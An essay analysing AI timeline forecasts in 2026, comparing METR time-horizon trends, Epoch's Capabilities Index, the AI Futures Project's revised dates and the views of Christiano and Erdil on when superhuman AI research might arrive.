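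Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from many tests into a single scale. It estimates both how hard each test is and how able each model is, so it can compare models that took different tests. GPT-4 scored 125.8, GPT-5 scored 150, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. The best score has recently risen by 14 or 15 points a year.

The two measures roughly agree. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months. The agreement is less impressive than it looks because both measures include many of the same kinds of task, with answers that a program can check.

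### From sixteen hours to a year

A person with a full-time job works about 2,000 hours a year. To get from a horizon of 16 hours to one of 2,000 hours takes

log₂(2,000 / 16) ≈ 7 doublings.

Counting from May 2026, the date depends on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Time needed | Year-long horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR's tasks since 2024 | 20 months | Early 2028 |
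| 4 months | Several readings in 2026 | 28 months | Late 2028 |
| 7 months | The trend from 2019 to 2025 | 49 months | Mid-2030 |

The starting point for the extrapolation is uncertain. METR warned in May that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then. Few of those tasks were that long, so one or two lucky successes could move the estimate a lot. Any value longer than the longest task also depends on the shape of the fitted curve.

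METR published an update to the test on November 20, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. At that pace, the horizon would grow from 40 hours in September 2026, when Astra came out, to a year of work in about May 2028, between the first two dates in the table.

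### What a year-long horizon would mean

An AI system with a year-long horizon could do half of the year-long tasks in METR's collection or a similar one. Those tasks come with clear instructions and, usually, a definite way to check the result, while a year of a scientist's work has neither.

The horizon may also lose its meaning as it grows. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) notes that even Andrew Wiles, who spent seven years on Fermat's last theorem, probably broke the work into intermediate results. If all long projects are made up of shorter ones, an AI system past a certain horizon could perhaps handle a project of any length. Otherwise, the measurement may stop making sense. Either way, the straight line on the graph would no longer describe what AI systems can do.

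Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* shows that a forecast of long time horizons need not come with a forecast that AI research will soon be automated. Its author expected AI systems to reach horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026 on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check. Yet he gave slightly less than a 30% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, though this was almost double his earlier estimate.

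Results on METR's new tasks suggest he was right to separate the two. Some of the tasks require the kind of judgement AI research needs. In one, Newsroom America reports, models designed new tests of AI, and the METR researchers who scored the designs considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The horizon doubled several times while models' performance on this kind of work stayed below the human standard.

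Naam criticizes the trend on different grounds. He compares METR's tasks with figures OpenAI and Google have published on real work inside the companies. At Google, AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes. At OpenAI, the task length for the same success rate was about 16 minutes, after Naam adjusted it upwards to allow for unclear requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on the index and METR's tasks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

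Some of that gap was predictable, because METR timed generally skilled people, and an expert who already knows a project might work up to ten times faster. A fixed gap would also delay a forecast less than its size suggests. Closing a 33-fold gap takes about five doublings, or some 20 months at four months each.

Naam's more damaging claim is that the gap is growing, because the horizon for real work at OpenAI rose much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. If so, extending METR's line will give dates that are increasingly too early. But four months is a short period, and researchers may hand harder jobs to better models, which would hide some of the improvement. The figures for real work still deserve more weight than the benchmark when dating an intelligence explosion, because the machines would have to do real AI research.

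### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project has been unusually open about using trends to forecast dates, and it has moved those dates both earlier and later. After publishing its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, the team moved its forecast for autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s and put superintelligence in 2034, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. Daniel Kokotajlo said then that things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario.

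The newspapers treated this as a retreat. The team replied in January 2026 that it had never been confident of 2027, according to the summary in Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027*. Kokotajlo had also said that the team's expected dates were already later than 2027 when it published the scenario. That is fair, but readers could be expected to take the year in the title as the team's forecast.

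In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo reported in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress had gone at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. They later raised this to about 75%. At 65%, the 21 months from the scenario's publication to the start of 2027 become 32, and the 33 months to the end of 2027 become 51. The scenario's progression from automated coding to superintelligence would therefore run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected a further delay because spending on compute and hiring could not keep growing so fast.

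AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" closer again, from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI system counts as an automated coder when a company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

The team originally used METR's horizon to forecast when this milestone would arrive, but Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) saw two serious problems with that method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, and perhaps no finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree about whether the doublings will speed up. If the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, seven doublings take 21 months instead of 28. If this continued forever, the horizon would become infinite after 40 months. A forecaster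 can get almost any date from the same data by changing the 10% figure.

They preferred instead to measure how much AI speeds up programmers. They subtract 1 from the speed-up, since a speed-up of 1 means AI gives no help, and work out how long the remainder takes to double. Suppose AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast today and an automated coder would make them 17 times as fast. The remainder has to grow from 0.5 to 16, which is five doublings. If each takes five months, the automated coder arrives in a little over two years. The method's main weakness is its data, since programmers have often misjudged how much AI helps them.

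### The November update

METR's report on Anthropic led Lifland, Halstead and colleagues to change their forecasts within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), they calculated that AI alone now makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be, which puts the company five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure.

Eli Lifland and his colleagues now forecast a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows down. A company with such a system would rather dismiss all its human researchers than keep the best of them and lose the AI. Lifland's own median estimate had been about 2030. The team also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

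Their methods produced these dates for the superhuman researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend programmers' own reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for the share of research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the extra speed-up gained per point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
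| Run the team's full model, keeping only the runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The methods are far from independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Most use figures from Anthropic, and several depend on how one recent period of progress compares with the past. If the company's improvement since late 2025 was a temporary burst, most of the dates are too early. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. METR attributed most of it to AI, so at least one of these explanations needs revising.

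The February date is the least convincing. Before the report, even the team's most aggressive forecast put the chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November at less than 4%. Filtering the model therefore means discarding nearly all its runs and relying on the few most extreme ones. When something so improbable under a model happens, the model may be wrong, and in that case the remaining runs are a poor guide to what comes next. Lifland and colleagues accept that the model went wrong and say they haven't settled why. When the team also required the runs to show a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May, the predicted date moved later.

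In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi says he thinks the update goes in the right direction but too far. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. He also complains that forecasters should have updated their forecasts months earlier, based on what the companies had said about their own progress.

Opinion among people who follow these trends swings a lot. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) recalls setting out early in the year to explain why people's expected dates for AGI were getting later, and calls the result possibly the worst-timed thing he has ever published. A forecast that follows the latest few months of data will also reflect the noise in them.

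### Christiano and Erdil

Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion by a simpler method. He leads the Alignment Research Center, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and helped invent the method of training models on human feedback. In November 2026 he told Dwarkesh Patel that there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down (*Paul Christiano*, 2026).

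*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) argues that AI is starting to automate AI research as it has already automated mathematics, so capabilities will probably rise much faster within a year or two. The comparison with mathematics is most open to doubt, because research directions can't be checked exactly the way mathematical proofs can.

A one-third chance within a year also means he thinks superintelligence probably won't arrive by November 2027. He didn't give a median date. If the chance stayed at a third in each following year, the cumulative chance would pass 50% in the summer of 2028.

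Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, has long been one of the more careful advocates of long timelines. In April 2025 he expected AI to take over all remote work in 2045 or later, and he saw no trend pointing to full automation within two or three years. He also expected difficulties from Moravec's paradox, the observation that many tasks that are easy for people, such as moving about and making sense of what they see, are hard for machines.

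Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that by November 2026 Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Patel also puts Erdil's chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, against more than 50% for Kokotajlo. Erdil himself gave 10% to 20% over the next three years. The 20% figure is consistent with the 2040 median. If an explosion would bring full automation, 20% of Erdil's probability falls before 2029 and another 30% between then and 2040.

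Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly over whether better software alone can drive an explosion through many factors of ten. Erdil thinks the evidence for this is too thin to justify high confidence. Kokotajlo expects AI research to be fully automated first, which he thinks is slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027. He expects weaknesses such as slow learning to disappear quickly after that, as research accelerates.

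Erdil's argument is stronger on the available evidence, because METR has measured only one increase in speed. Yet even he puts the chance of an explosion before 2029 at roughly one in six, which is far from saying that it must wait for distant conditions. The two men agreed that their probabilities were not hugely different and that the world needs a plan either way.

### What each kind of argument would have predicted

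Extending a trend means assuming that no missing condition will stop it, or at least that developers will keep clearing obstacles about as fast as before. The argument from prerequisites depends on some missing condition stopping the trend. Neither assumption comes from the data, but the years since GPT-4 allow a rough comparison of the two.

Take GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023 and the old doubling time of seven months. By September 2026 there would have been six doublings, giving a horizon of

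3.5 × 2⁶ = 224 minutes,

or just under four hours. The reported figure for Astra is about forty. Epoch's index tells a similar story. The best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, so someone who extended the earlier pace from GPT-4 would have expected a score of around 153 by now instead of 167. The simple trends were wrong because they were too slow. *AI 2027* assumed a much faster pace, and progress in 2025 fell short of it.

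This comparison makes trends look slightly more reliable than they are, because METR published its graph only in 2025 and people are more likely to remember trends that continued than trends that stopped.

The prerequisite argument's predictions depend on which condition is supposed to be missing. Someone who thought in 2023 that machines needed a new theory of intelligence to solve unfamiliar problems would have expected them to keep failing tests like ARC-AGI, and would have been wrong. Someone who said that machines lacked lasting memory or sound research judgement would have done much better, since both weaknesses remained in late 2026. But if METR is right about Anthropic, it would probably have been wrong to predict that these gaps would keep AI from speeding up AI research at all.

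Of the proposed preconditions, magic-like technology and a united humanity were the worst guides to those years. Neither arrived, and their absence had no visible effect on the pace of progress. People who insisted on them correctly expected no singularity by 2026, but so did Kurzweil and most of the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys. Because nearly everyone made that prediction, we can't use it to judge whose reasons were right.

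The forecasts for 2027 differ more sharply. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed.
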